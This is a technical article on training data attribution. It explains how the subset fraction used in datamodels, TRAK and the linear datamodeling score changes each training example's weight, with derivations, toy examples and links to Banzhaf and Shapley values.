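# Subset size in datamodels, TRAK and the linear datamodeling score

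## Why attribution methods train on random subsets

Training data attribution studies how the examples in a training set affect a model's behavior. An attribution method scores every training example for its effect on the model's output on a given input. Researchers use these scores to explain predictions, find mislabeled or poisoned data, and decide which data to keep. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) sorts the methods into two families. Some retrain the model on different parts of the training set and compare the results. Others avoid most retraining and use gradients, which measure how the output or error would change if the model's parameters changed slightly.

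Several retraining methods train thousands of models, each on a random subset that leaves out a large part of the data. The subset fraction, α, is the share of the training set used for each model. With n = 50,000 training examples and α = 0.5, each model trains on a different random 25,000.

The target example is the input whose output is being explained, and f(S) is the output on it after training on a set S. For classifiers, the usual output is the margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong class, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Some papers instead use the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's probability for the correct class. Plain correctness is a poor substitute for either because it often stays the same whichever subset the model is trained on, leaving no variation to attribute to the training data. In *Datamodels*,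 Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that every model or no model classified correctly over 30% of the test images.

### The effect of one example depends on the others

Suppose a training set contains two copies of a photograph of a hairless cat, and the target example is a test picture of a similar cat. To use invented numbers, the margin is 2 when the model trains on both copies. Removing either copy alone leaves the margin at 2, because the other supplies the same information. Removing both lowers it to −2, and the model classifies the cat as a dog.

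The marginal effect of the first copy is the change in output from adding it to a given set S of other examples, f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S). This effect depends on S. It is 0 if S contains the other copy and 4 if S does not. Training examples that can replace one another in this way are redundant. Two examples are complementary if they have their effect only when both are present, so removing either one eliminates the whole effect.

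Exact duplicates are an extreme case of a common pattern. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that a group of related training examples generally has a much larger effect than the sum of its members' individual effects. In *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, Bai and Zhi (2026) analyze an idealized model in which the data fall into groups and training on one member of a group is as useful as training on all of them. The first member added to the training set receives the group's full value, and every later member receives zero. They conclude that an example's value is a function of what else is in the set and can't be reduced to a single number.

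A method that reports one number per example therefore has to settle which other examples are present. There are three obvious choices.

Leave-one-out influence, the oldest of the measures, is the effect of removing one example from the full training set. For the hairless cat, it is 0 for each copy, although the copies together decide the prediction. In Bai and Zhi's model, it is exactly zero for every example that has at least one redundant partner. It overstates the influence of complementary examples, because it assigns the whole joint effect of a pair to each member.

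One can instead add the example to an empty set, where redundancy can't hide its effect. If the margin with no training data is 0, each copy scores the full 4, so the two scores add up to 8 for a joint effect of 4. Each example in a complementary pair would score 0. A more basic problem is that a network trained on one photograph has seen only one class, so its behavior has little bearing on a model trained on 50,000.

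The remaining option is to measure the effect of including the example in a random subset, averaged over many subsets. At α = 0.5, the second copy is present in about half the subsets. The first copy's marginal effect is 0 in those subsets and 4 in the rest, so it averages about 2. The second copy gets the same credit, and the two credits add up to the joint effect. At another α they would not, because the chance that the other copy is present changes.

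Averaging over contexts can use subsets of different sizes rather than a fixed fraction of the data. Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou (2019) proposed in *What is your data worth?*, averages an example's marginal effect over subsets of every size, from empty to full. Each copy of the cat would again get 2. But the exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of examples, and even their approximation adds examples one at a time and retrains as it goes. They save time by stopping once the set is large and redundant enough that one more example changes little.

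### Noise, cost and the origin of the practice

Leave-one-out suffers from training noise as well as redundancy. Two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds give different outputs, and this difference can easily exceed the effect of one example among thousands. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) notes that both the remaining data and the noise can obscure the effect of an omission.

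Repeated training averages the noise away, but it takes many runs because each run with one example missing is informative only about that example. Feldman and Zhang (2020) calculated in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that estimating the leave-one-out influence of all n examples to within a standard deviation σ takes on the order of n/σ² training runs. For 50,000 examples and σ below 0.1, that means millions of runs.

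The present practice comes from Feldman and Zhang's remedy, which used random subsamples to study single examples. Statisticians had long used such subsamples to study the behavior of an analysis as a whole. Feldman and Zhang trained each model on a random 70% of the data. For each training example, they calculated the accuracy on the target of the models trained with it, minus the accuracy of the models trained without it. Every model contributes to the estimate for every training example, so the number of runs falls to the order of 1/σ², with no factor of n, as long as α isn't close to 0 or 1. They used 2,000 models for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and 4,000 for each of two smaller datasets.

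Training on a larger fraction of the data brings the estimate closer to leave-one-out but leaves fewer models that lack any given example. Feldman and Zhang chose 70% as a rough balance, which was enough to find strong links between single images. On ImageNet, they identified 1,641 pairs in which one memorized training image raised accuracy on one test image by an estimated 15 percentage points or more. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 had only one such training image. Because each model lacked 30% of the data, a training image with a near-duplicate could still show an effect when the duplicate happened to be missing.

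### From subsets to a datamodel

Ilyas and colleagues also used random subsets, but they set out to predict the output from the list of examples included rather than estimate one example's effect at a time. They call such a predictor a datamodel. It uses only which training images were included, not what they look like. Its input is an inclusion vector, a list of n entries with a 1 for each example in the subset and a 0 for each example outside it.

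The procedure for one target example runs as follows.

1. Fix α and draw m random subsets S₁, …, S_m of the training set, each of size αn.
2. Train a model from scratch on each subset.
3. Record each model's margin on the target example, and pair it with the inclusion vector of its subset.
4. Set aside further pairs for tuning and for testing.
5. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margins from the inclusion vectors.

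With **1**ⱼ for the inclusion vector of Sⱼ, the regression finds the weights w and the constant w₀ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(w^{\top}\mathbf{1}_{j}+w_0-f(S_j)\right)^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|$$

The first term is the average squared error. The second is the lasso penalty, which pushes small weights to exactly zero, on the assumption that a given prediction depends on only some of the training data. Ilyas and colleagues choose λ separately for each target example, using the pairs set aside for tuning. Each training example gets one datamodel weight, the amount that the prediction rises or falls when that example is included. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) show in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* that, without the penalty and with enough models, this weight is essentially the example's average marginal effect over random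 subsets.

The expensive part is step 2, but it does not have to be repeated for each target. For CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks, at about 17 seconds each on one A100 processor, and fitted datamodels for all 10,000 test images and all 50,000 training images from that one pool. (When the target is itself a training image, they leave out the models that trained on it.)

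Regression on margins predicts model outputs much better than Feldman and Zhang's subtraction. Ilyas and colleagues compared the two with 100,000 models each. Subtracting average correctness gave scores whose sums had a rank correlation of 0.053 with the true outputs. Subtracting average margins raised this to 0.213, and lasso regression on margins raised it to 0.320. Most of the gain came from switching from correctness to margins, which fits the earlier point about images that models always classify correctly or always misclassify.

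### A training set of four

A small example shows what the regression does. The training set has four examples: the two cat copies, a dog that resembles the target and lowers the target's margin by 2, and a truck that has no effect. At α = 0.5 each subset has two members, so there are six possible subsets. The constant w₀ is fixed at zero, and the penalty is zero for now.

| Subset | Inclusion vector | Margin after training | Prediction fitted to all six |
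|---|---|---|---|
| copy 1, dog | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1.33 |
| copy 2, dog | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1.33 |
| copy 1, truck | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 3.33 |
| copy 2, truck | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 3.33 |
| dog, truck | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −2 | −0.67 |
| copy 1, copy 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 5.33 |

Suppose the random draw produces only the first five subsets. Weights of 4 for each copy, −2 for the dog and 0 for the truck reproduce the margins of all five exactly. But these weights predict 8 for the two copies together, while training gives 4. They don't reflect the redundancy because none of the five subsets contains both copies.

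With the sixth subset included, no four weights fit all six subsets exactly. Least squares gives 2.67 to each copy, −1.33 to the dog and 0.67 to the truck. The 2.67 is a compromise between a copy's marginal effect of 4 beside the dog or the truck and 0 beside the other copy. The truck's weight is an artefact of the subset size. A subset of two that contains the truck cannot contain both copies, and the fitted weight reflects this. The distortion shrinks as the training set grows.

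Adding a lasso penalty with λ = 2/3 changes the weights to 2, 2, 0 and 0. This removes the truck's spurious weight but also the dog's real one, so a zero weight doesn't prove that an example has no effect.

### TRAK and the linear datamodeling score

Hundreds of thousands of training runs are practical for little besides small image classifiers. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attribution method of the same name that estimates training-data effects from compressed gradients of a few trained models. Each of these models still trains on its own random subset, which Park and colleagues intended to improve the handling of duplicated and redundant examples.

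Park and colleagues' TRAK paper also introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS). *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) describes it as a standard metric for evaluating attribution methods. To compute it, researchers retrain models on fresh random subsets, add up a method's scores for the examples in each subset, and compare the subsets' ranking by these sums with their ranking by the retrained models' outputs. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each containing half the training set (α = 0.5), and trained five models on each.

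α can enter when fitting a datamodel, computing TRAK scores or grading either of them, and the values need not agree. The choice can change which training examples get the largest weights. For one CIFAR-10 test image, the largest datamodel weights at α = 0.1 belonged to a set of near-duplicates that were not among the top-weighted examples at α = 0.5; for other images the reverse happened. Anyone choosing a fraction therefore has to consider which training examples appear influential at each α and how well a sum of their separate scores predicts what the model will do.

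## What a datamodel weight measures at each subset fraction

Suppose that each training example enters a subset independently with probability α, as if by the toss of a weighted coin, and that the number of trained models is unlimited. A linear datamodel fitted without a penalty then gives each example a weight equal to its average marginal effect at that α:

$$w_i(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\right]$$

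Here S is a random subset of the other n − 1 examples, each present with probability α, and f is the output averaged over training seeds.

The equality doesn't require the effects of training examples to be additive. It holds even where the datamodel predicts the output badly, so a weight can be a correct average effect and still poorly predict the effect in a particular subset.

### A difference between two averages

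The equality follows from least squares in a few lines. Let xᵢ be the entry for example i in the inclusion vector. With unlimited models, the regression minimizes the expected squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(S)-w_0-\sum_j w_j x_j\right)^2\right]$$

Training noise raises this error by the same amount whatever the weights are, so it has no bearing on where the minimum lies. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to the constant and to every weight is zero. The prediction errors therefore average zero and have no correlation with any xᵢ, which gives

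$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,f(S))=\sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,x_j)$$

The examples enter the subset independently, so every covariance on the right is zero except that of xᵢ with itself, which is α(1 − α). The weight is therefore the covariance on the left divided by α(1 − α).

If A is the average output over subsets that contain example i, and B is the average over subsets that lack it, then the overall average is αA + (1 − α)B and the covariance is α(1 − α)(A − B). Dividing the covariance by α(1 − α) gives wᵢ = A − B.

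Whether a subset contains example i is independent of which other examples it contains, so the subsets used for A and B have the same mix of other examples. The difference A − B is therefore the average marginal effect of i.

Each copy of the hairless-cat photograph affects the model's output only when the other copy is absent, so its weight is 4(1 − α). This weight is 3.6 at α = 0.1, 2 at α = 0.5, as found earlier, and 0.4 at α = 0.9.

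Saunshi and colleagues prove the equality for every α between 0 and 1 in their Theorem 2.2. They split f into a constant and a part for each example, each pair, and so on up to the whole training set, so that the parts are uncorrelated over random subsets. Least squares keeps the constant and the single-example parts and leaves the rest as error. The split, including the single-example parts, depends on α because parts that are uncorrelated at one fraction are generally correlated at another.

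### A slope on the diagonal

A geometric version of the same result makes the role of α easier to see. Instead of one probability for all examples, give each example its own probability pᵢ of entering the training set. The expected output is then

$$F(p_1,\dots,p_n)=\sum_{S} f(S)\prod_{i\in S}p_i\prod_{i\notin S}(1-p_i)$$

This function is the multilinear extension of f, which Guillermo Owen introduced into game theory in 1972. It equals the output for a single training set when every pᵢ is 0 or 1, and otherwise interpolates between the outputs for different training sets.

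F has no squared terms, so it is linear in each pᵢ when the other probabilities are fixed. Its slope in pᵢ is therefore its change as pᵢ goes from 0 to 1, which is the expected output with example i minus the expected output without it. At (α, …, α), this slope is the average marginal effect, and hence the datamodel weight. For the two cat photographs alone, F is −2 + 4(p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂), so its slope in p₁ is 4(1 − p₂), or 4(1 − α) when p₂ = α.

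Ilyas and colleagues give this argument in an appendix, where they describe influence estimates at a given α as a local linear approximation of F around (α, …, α). The game theorists Marichal and Mathonet had already proved in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) that the coefficients of the best linear least-squares fit are these slopes, even when players have different probabilities of joining. They credit the case α = 0.5 to Hammer and Holzman.

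F itself doesn't depend on α. The choice of fraction only selects the point, on the diagonal from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1), at which to take the slopes. If the effects of training examples simply add up, F is flat like a tilted plane and the weights are the same at every fraction. Otherwise a weight changes along the diagonal at the rate

$$\frac{dw_i}{d\alpha}=\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{E}\left[f(S\cup\{i,j\})-f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S\cup\{j\})+f(S)\right]$$

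where S is now a random subset of the examples other than i and j. Each term compares the effect of i beside j with its effect when j is absent. The term is negative for redundant examples and positive for complementary ones. As α rises, an example with mostly redundant partners loses weight, and an example with mostly complementary partners gains it.

Weights fitted at one fraction are not enough to calculate the weights at another. Marichal and Mathonet's formula for moving between two sets of probabilities requires the interactions among pairs, triples and all larger groups, which a linear datamodel does not contain. Saunshi and colleagues point out that an arbitrary function f could behave very differently at α = 0.5 and α = 0.6. They expect a trained network to change little between fractions that close together, but leave this to be established by theory and experiment.

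The sum of all the weights at one fraction is the rate at which the average output rises with α, because each weight is a slope and raising α raises every pᵢ at once.

### Subsets of a fixed size

In practice, Ilyas and colleagues drew subsets of exactly αn examples, so subsets that include example i contain one fewer of the other examples than subsets that exclude it.

Because every subset has αn members, adding c to every weight and subtracting cαn from the constant leaves every prediction unchanged. The data therefore determine only the differences between weights. The difference wᵢ − wⱼ is the average change in output when example i replaces example j, over random sets of αn − 1 other examples.

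The earlier training set of two cat copies, a dog and a truck is an example of this shift. Its least-squares weights were 2.67, 2.67, −1.33 and 0.67, with the constant at zero. Lowering every weight by 0.67 and raising the constant to 1.33 gives the same six predictions. The weights become 2, 2, −2 and 0, which removes the truck's spurious weight. These new weights are exactly the average marginal effects under independent inclusion at α = 0.5.

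A lasso penalty removes most of the ambiguity. Among sets of weights that make the same predictions, it favors those with the smallest sum of absolute values, which are the ones whose median weight is zero. A median of zero is sensible for a large training set, where most examples hardly affect a given target.

The two sampling methods also become more similar as the training set grows. With n = 50,000 and α = 0.5, independent inclusion produces subsets of 25,000 examples on average, with a standard deviation of about 112. The formulas below assume independent inclusion, but at this scale they apply almost unchanged to fixed-size subsets.

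### The two ends of the range

As α approaches 1, the probability that all the other examples are present approaches 1, and the weight approaches leave-one-out influence. As α approaches 0, the probability that they are all absent approaches 1, and the weight approaches the effect of adding the example to an empty training set. The two simplest measures of influence are therefore the ends of a continuous range of datamodel weights.

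Researchers use subsets that are far from both the empty set and the full training set. With 50,000 training examples, a subset at α = 0.1 contains about 5,000 of them, and a subset at α = 0.99 leaves out about 500.

Even at the same α, how close a weight is to the leave-one-out effect depends on how many other examples matter to the target. If an example's effect depends on only one other, then at α = 0.9 the other one is in 90% of subsets, so the weight is mostly a leave-one-out effect. If it depends on nine others, all nine are present in only 39% of subsets, and the weight can be far from the leave-one-out effect.

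### Redundant, complementary and threshold groups

Three idealized groups of examples show how much the weights can change with the subset fraction. For each group, the output is 1 if the subset meets some condition and 0 otherwise, and examples outside the group have no effect.

If any one of k redundant examples is enough for an output of 1, adding example i changes the output only when the subset contains none of the other k − 1. This happens with probability (1 − α)^(k−1), which is therefore the weight of each example. For k = 10, the weight is 0.387 at α = 0.1, 0.134 at α = 0.2 and 0.002 at α = 0.5. At α = 0.5, all ten weights are close to zero even though the group completely determines the output.

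The weights of a redundant group need not add up to its joint effect. At α = 0.1 the ten weights add up to 3.87, although including the whole group raises the output by only 1. The sum is so high because, at small α, the chance that a subset contains at least one of the ten rises steeply with α.

The k examples are complementary if the output is 1 only when all of them are present. Example i then affects the output only if the other k − 1 are present, so each weight is α^(k−1). This is the formula for the redundant case with α in place of 1 − α. For ten complementary examples, each weight is 0.387 at α = 0.9, 0.002 at α = 0.5 and 10^(−9) at α = 0.1.

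Between these two cases lies a group of g examples of which at least k are needed, whichever they are. Adding example i tips the balance only if exactly k − 1 of the other g − 1 are present. Each weight is therefore the binomial probability

$$w_i(\alpha)=\binom{g-1}{k-1}\alpha^{k-1}(1-\alpha)^{g-k}$$

The weight peaks at α = (k − 1)/(g − 1), where its derivative is zero. At this fraction, a subset contains on average k − 1 other group members, one short of the threshold. If a model needs three of eleven similar photographs, the peak is at α = 0.2. The peak is at 0 in the redundant case (k = 1) and at 1 in the complementary case (k = g).

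Real training data can combine these patterns. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a task that requires composing three relations, with each group of training data supplying one relation. Groups that supplied different relations were complementary, and groups that supplied the same relation were redundant.

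In a small example, the model needs two facts, and each fact has two sources. Adding a source matters if the other source for the same fact is absent and at least one source for the other fact is present. At subset fraction α, the weight is therefore (1 − α)(1 − (1 − α)²), which peaks at about α = 0.42. The weight is small at high fractions because the two sources for each fact are redundant, and at low fractions because the model needs both facts.

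| Condition for an output of 1 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any one of 10 examples | 0.387 | 0.134 | 0.002 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| all of 3 examples | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.250 | 0.563 | 0.810 |
| at least 3 of 11 examples | 0.194 | 0.302 | 0.044 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| one of two sources for each of two facts | 0.171 | 0.288 | 0.375 | 0.234 | 0.099 |

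These examples exaggerate the dependence on α because their output jumps from 0 to 1. A different choice of output can weaken the dependence or even remove it. Saunshi and colleagues consider a group of related training examples in which the probability of the correct class follows an S-shaped curve as the share of the group in the subset grows. The weights for that probability vary with α, but its log-odds is linear in the number of group members present, so every member has the same log-odds weight at every α.

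Margins behave somewhat like log-odds, since they can keep growing after the probability is close to 1. A near-duplicate may therefore still raise the margin a little when the image it duplicates is also in the subset, whereas the idealized calculation predicts no effect. Experiments on real images are needed to determine how strongly real weights depend on the subset fraction.

### A reversal in the ranking

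Practitioners often want only the training examples with the largest weights. Changing the subset fraction can reverse the order of these examples too.

If the training set also contains an unrelated example that raises the output by 0.05 whatever else is present, that example's weight is 0.05 at every fraction. Each of the ten redundant examples has a weight of (1 − α)⁹, which is above 0.05 when α is below about 0.28. At α = 0.2 their weights are 0.134, so all ten rank above the unrelated example. At α = 0.5 the unrelated example ranks first, with a weight about 25 times theirs.

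Both orders persist however many models are trained, so neither is due to estimation error. At α = 0.5, almost every subset contains at least one of the ten, so adding another rarely changes the output, and the small constant effect is larger on average. At α = 0.2, about 13% of subsets contain none of the other nine for any given member, and adding that member to one of these subsets changes the output by 1.

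The α at which the order reverses depends heavily on the size of the group. Each example in a redundant pair has a larger weight than the unrelated example until α = 0.95, whereas the weights in a group of a hundred fall below it at about α = 0.03. A list of top examples at α = 0.5 can therefore include a pair of near-duplicates but miss a large group of similar images that matters more as a whole.

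Complementary examples change rank in the opposite direction as α increases. When all three examples in a group are needed, each has a weight of α². They rank below the unrelated example until α reaches about 0.22, and above it after that.

### What the lasso penalty removes

So far the weights have had no penalty. Datamodels normally use the lasso, and its effect on the weights also depends on α.

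Let uᵢ be the unpenalized weight. With independent inclusion and unlimited models, moving the weights away from these values raises the expected squared error by α(1 − α)Σ(wᵢ − uᵢ)². The regression can then settle each weight separately, by minimizing

$$\alpha(1-\alpha)(w_i-u_i)^2+\lambda|w_i|$$

Moving wᵢ away from zero lowers this quantity only if |uᵢ| exceeds λ/(2α(1 − α)). Weights smaller in magnitude than this threshold become exactly zero, and larger ones shrink toward zero by the threshold. Theorem 2.2 of Saunshi and colleagues contains an equivalent formula.

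For the same λ, the threshold is 2λ at α = 0.5, about 3.1λ at α = 0.2 and about 5.6λ at α = 0.1. It rises as α approaches 0 or 1 because xᵢ varies less there. If nearly all subsets lack an example, its weight explains little of the variation in the output, but the penalty on a weight of a given size is the same at every α.

With λ = 0.02, raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 shifts the nonzero weights from the ten redundant examples to the unrelated one. At α = 0.1 the threshold is 0.111, and each redundant example has a weight of 0.276 while the unrelated example has a weight of zero. At α = 0.5 the threshold is 0.04, and only the unrelated example has a nonzero weight, of 0.01. The unrelated example has the same effect at both fractions, so its zero weight at α = 0.1 is due entirely to the penalty.

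In practice, each datamodel has its own tuned λ, so the multipliers above don't predict how many weights a real datamodel keeps at each α. They do mean that two lists of nonzero weights can differ because of the threshold as well as the marginal effects. Equalizing the threshold at two fractions requires scaling λ in proportion to α(1 − α), which makes it 0.36 times as large at α = 0.1 as at α = 0.5.

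In the same idealized setting, a penalty on the squared weights instead multiplies them all by the same factor, α(1 − α)/(α(1 − α) + λ). It therefore sets none to zero and keeps their order.

### Averages over several fractions

Averaging over many subset fractions avoids having to choose one. Game theorists have studied such averages for decades as ways to divide credit among the players in a coalition. Here the players are training examples, and a coalition's worth is the output of a model trained on it.

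The Banzhaf value of a player is the equally weighted average of its marginal effects over all subsets of the other players. Including each player with probability 0.5 makes all subsets equally likely, so an unpenalized datamodel weight at α = 0.5 is a Banzhaf value. At any other single fraction, it is a weighted Banzhaf value.

The Shapley value is the uniform average of these weights over all fractions α from 0 to 1. Drawing α uniformly makes every subset size from 0 to n − 1 equally likely, as in Data Shapley. More generally, Li and Yu state in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* that the semivalues, a family of credit schemes, are averages of weighted Banzhaf values over some distribution of α.

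The benefit of averaging the weights uniformly over α is that the resulting Shapley values add up to the output with all the training data minus the output with none. This holds because the weights at each α sum to the slope of the average output along the diagonal. Each member of the redundant group of ten gets 1/10, so the ten values add up to their joint effect of 1, and each ranks above the unrelated example, which keeps its 0.05.

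However, the average no longer shows how many of a group's examples are needed. In the threshold case, each of the g examples gets 1/g, whatever the value of k. Ten examples therefore get the same Shapley values whether any one of them is enough or all ten are needed. Their weights at α = 0.1 would differ between these two cases by a factor of hundreds of millions.

The argument for the Banzhaf value is that it tolerates training noise. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, measured the value of training images for a network's overall accuracy several times, using different random seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value. They prove that, among semivalues, the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest errors in the outputs before the order of two examples can reverse.

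Their proof covers only pairs in which one example is better than the other, on average, at every subset size, so it leaves out pairs like the redundant and unrelated examples above, whose order depends on the size. Even if noise is the only concern, α = 0.5 isn't always best. Li and Yu found that the most stable fraction varied between datasets, and under their own model of the noise it is 0.5 only in a special case.

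Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, use several subset fractions to define the Average Marginal Effect. For each model, they draw a fraction at random from a short list, usually 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and then include each example with that probability. The result is the average of the four single-fraction weights.

Lin and colleagues estimate it with one lasso regression on all the models together, using a modified inclusion vector. With plain zeros and ones, models trained at fractions 0.4 and 0.6 would get 1.5 times the weight of those at 0.2 and 0.8, because inclusion varies more near the middle. The entries for different examples would also be correlated, since a higher fraction makes every example more likely to be present. They avoid both problems by entering 1/α for an example that is present and −1/(1 − α) for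 one that is absent, up to a common factor. These entries grow without limit as α approaches 0 or 1, so Lin and colleagues exclude fractions near both ends when they estimate Shapley values, and accept a small error.

Their tests used poisoned data, where the examples responsible for a prediction are known. One test, which resembled the redundant group of ten, used handwritten digits from 3,578 sources, each representing one writer. Ten poisoned sources all contained the same writer's digits under a single false label. The method found 78.9% of the poisoned sources when it used the list of four fractions, and 7.8% when it used α = 0.5 alone with the same number of models. Neither version flagged a clean source.

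No single fraction worked well in all of Lin and colleagues' tests. How well a fraction worked also varied between targets within one dataset. For one poisoned CIFAR-10 prediction, α = 0.4 identified half of the responsible images and α = 0.6 identified none. For another, α = 0.6 identified twice as many as α = 0.4. Averaging across fractions protects against a bad choice, and it often did better than the best single fraction. However, it uses some models at fractions where the relevant examples have almost no effect. This lowered the results on the handwritten digits, though Lin and colleagues describe such losses as rare and small.

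The choice of which fractions to average over can decide the ranking, just as the choice of a single fraction can. Averaged over 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the ten redundant examples have a weight of 0.036 each, and the unrelated example ranks first with 0.05. Lin and colleagues use lower fractions, from 0.01 to 0.5, when they fine-tune an existing model on each subset instead of training from scratch. Averaged over those fractions, the ten redundant examples would have a weight of 0.248 each and rank well above the unrelated example.

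## Choosing a fraction for the kind of influence sought

Anyone who fits datamodels at a single fraction α has to choose one that suits the question. Ilyas and colleagues hypothesize that large fractions suit predictions that depend on a few training examples (local effects), while small fractions suit predictions that depend on a large group (global effects). They say that they lack a clear theory of how α affects the weights.

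Their example of a global effect is an ordinary photograph of a plane against a blue sky. A large random subset nearly always contains plenty of similar photographs, so the model classifies the target confidently whichever ones are missing. The regression therefore gives each photograph little weight, although together they may matter a great deal. Smaller subsets sometimes contain few such photographs. The margin then falls, and the regression spreads the drop across the group. Under the threshold formula from the previous section, if a model needs 100 of 1,000 similar planes, each plane's weight peaks at about 0.04 near α = 0.1 and is practically zero at α = 0.5.

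For a local effect, Ilyas and colleagues consider an atypical image that the model gets right only because of a few training images. At a high fraction, the margin drops only in the occasional subset that lacks one of these training images, so the regression can identify them. At a low fraction, nearly every subset lacks some of them, along with most of the other data, and Ilyas and colleagues expect the regression to spread the variation in the margin over many missing images.

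This argument mixes two effects of α. If the few images are complementary, their weights are actually smaller at low α. But if the target depends on a single image whose effect doesn't depend on the others, a low α only makes that image's weight harder to estimate, because few models are trained on it.

Ilyas and colleagues also illustrate the idea with a nearest-neighbor classifier on points in a plane. At high α, only the points closest to the target have sizable weights, and at low α the weights extend over a wider neighborhood. If the classifier copies the label of the single nearest training point, the point ranked r in distance from the target can affect the output only when all r − 1 nearer points are absent, which happens with probability (1 − α)^(r−1). At α = 0.1, this probability is 0.66 for the fifth-nearest point and 0.14 for the twentieth. At α = 0.5, it is 0.06 for the fifth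 and about two in a million for the twentieth.

### Near-duplicates and the size of a group

Near-duplicates of the target are a difficult case for the rule. Ilyas and colleagues list them among the small groups that high fractions should reveal. But in their comparison of CIFAR-10 images, described in the first section, a set of near-duplicates had the largest weights at α = 0.1 and was missing from the top images at α = 0.5.

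Redundancy can explain this. Suppose the training set contains four near-duplicates of the target, and any one of them is enough to produce their joint effect. Each then has a weight of (1 − α)³ times that effect, which is 0.73 times at α = 0.1 and 0.13 times at α = 0.5. The group is tiny, but it behaves like the planes because its members can replace one another. Nothing can replace a lone near-duplicate in this way, so its weight need not fall as α rises.

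Group size is therefore an incomplete guide, and the share of the group that a model needs matters more. Low fractions suit groups of any size in which a small share is enough, and high fractions suit groups in which nearly every member is necessary. Choosing by size works for the plane and the atypical image because the large group is redundant and the small one is not.

Near-duplicates are common enough to matter in practice. Ilyas and colleagues showed annotators each CIFAR-10 test image beside the training images with the largest datamodel weights. For about 10% of the test images, more than half the annotators judged that at least one of these training images showed the same scene.

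### A simulation with groups of known size

Ilyas and colleagues tested the hypothesis in a simulation where they controlled the size of every group. They used linear regression as the model, with 125 training examples and 150 binary features. Each feature had a probability of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 of being present in any given example. The examples that share a feature form a group, so the groups overlapped and ranged from about 12 to about 62 examples. The label of each example was a weighted sum of its features plus random noise.

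With more features than examples, many regression solutions fit the training labels exactly. The experiment used the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. For each α, this regression was fitted on random subsets, one million in all, and its predictions on 125 held-out examples were recorded. Datamodels were then fitted to those predictions by ordinary least squares.

To score a fraction, they took each feature in turn and removed its whole group from the full training set. The score was the correlation between the actual change in each held-out prediction and the change the datamodel predicted, which is the sum of the removed examples' weights. They calculated this correlation separately for each feature frequency. It peaked at higher values of α for rarer features, as hypothesized.

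This is the cleanest evidence for the hypothesis because the groups are known, a million subsets make sampling error negligible, and no lasso penalty removes small weights. Retraining also adds no noise, since the regression has only one solution for each subset.

But differences in training set size could also explain the test's results. Removing the group for a feature with frequency 0.1 leaves about 90% of the data, while removing the group for one with frequency 0.5 leaves about half. A high α may suit rare features simply because its subsets are closer in size to the training sets being compared. Removing groups from random subsets of the same size would help separate the two explanations.

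The groups are also large relative to the training set. The rarest feature appears in a tenth of the examples, which would be 5,000 images in CIFAR-10, the size of a whole class. The simulation's results therefore apply much more to broad subpopulations than to a handful of near-duplicates.

### What changes in real images

For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues show several test images beside their top training images at different fractions. The lists differ visibly, and in both directions, as the first section noted. Ilyas and colleagues do not report how often the lists differ or how many images the lists share. They say they chose the test images at random for some of their other displays, but they do not say so for these.

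They make the same comparison on Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a collection of satellite images labeled by land use, and here some of the targets are chosen at random. This comparison is also by eye, although FMoW would allow a measured one because its images have geographic coordinates. A program can use these to check whether the top training images show nearly the same place as the target. Ilyas and colleagues used the coordinates to show that datamodels find such images more often than distances between a neural network's representations do, but they did not report the rate separately for each α.

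They also compared the number of nonzero weights at different fractions. They write in the caption that sparsity decreases with higher α, in line with the idea that high fractions capture the effects of smaller groups. Lower sparsity usually means more nonzero weights, but that idea implies fewer at high α. Their reasoning makes sense only if they use "sparsity" for the number of nonzero weights, so that a datamodel at high α has nonzero weights for fewer training images.

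Even on that reading, the counts are weak evidence about group size. The lasso removes different weights at different fractions, as the previous section showed. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five times as many models at α = 0.1 as at α = 0.5, and a regression fitted to more models can distinguish smaller weights from noise. Either difference could change the number of nonzero weights even if the underlying effects stayed the same.

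The last comparison is of clusters, which Ilyas and colleagues formed by grouping targets with similar lists of weights. The resulting groups were visually coherent within a class. They show the leading clusters of horses at α = 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75, but don't measure how the clusters differ. For their main display they chose α = 0.2, which fits the advice to use low fractions for subpopulations. This is an example of a fraction that works, but it isn't evidence that 0.2 is better than 0.5.

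### Smaller subsets also train weaker models

In all these image comparisons, the quality of the models changes along with the fraction. Ilyas and colleagues report the following accuracies.

| Subset fraction | CIFAR-10 accuracy | FMoW accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71.6% | not reported |
| 0.2 | 81.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.5 | 89.6% | 26.0% |
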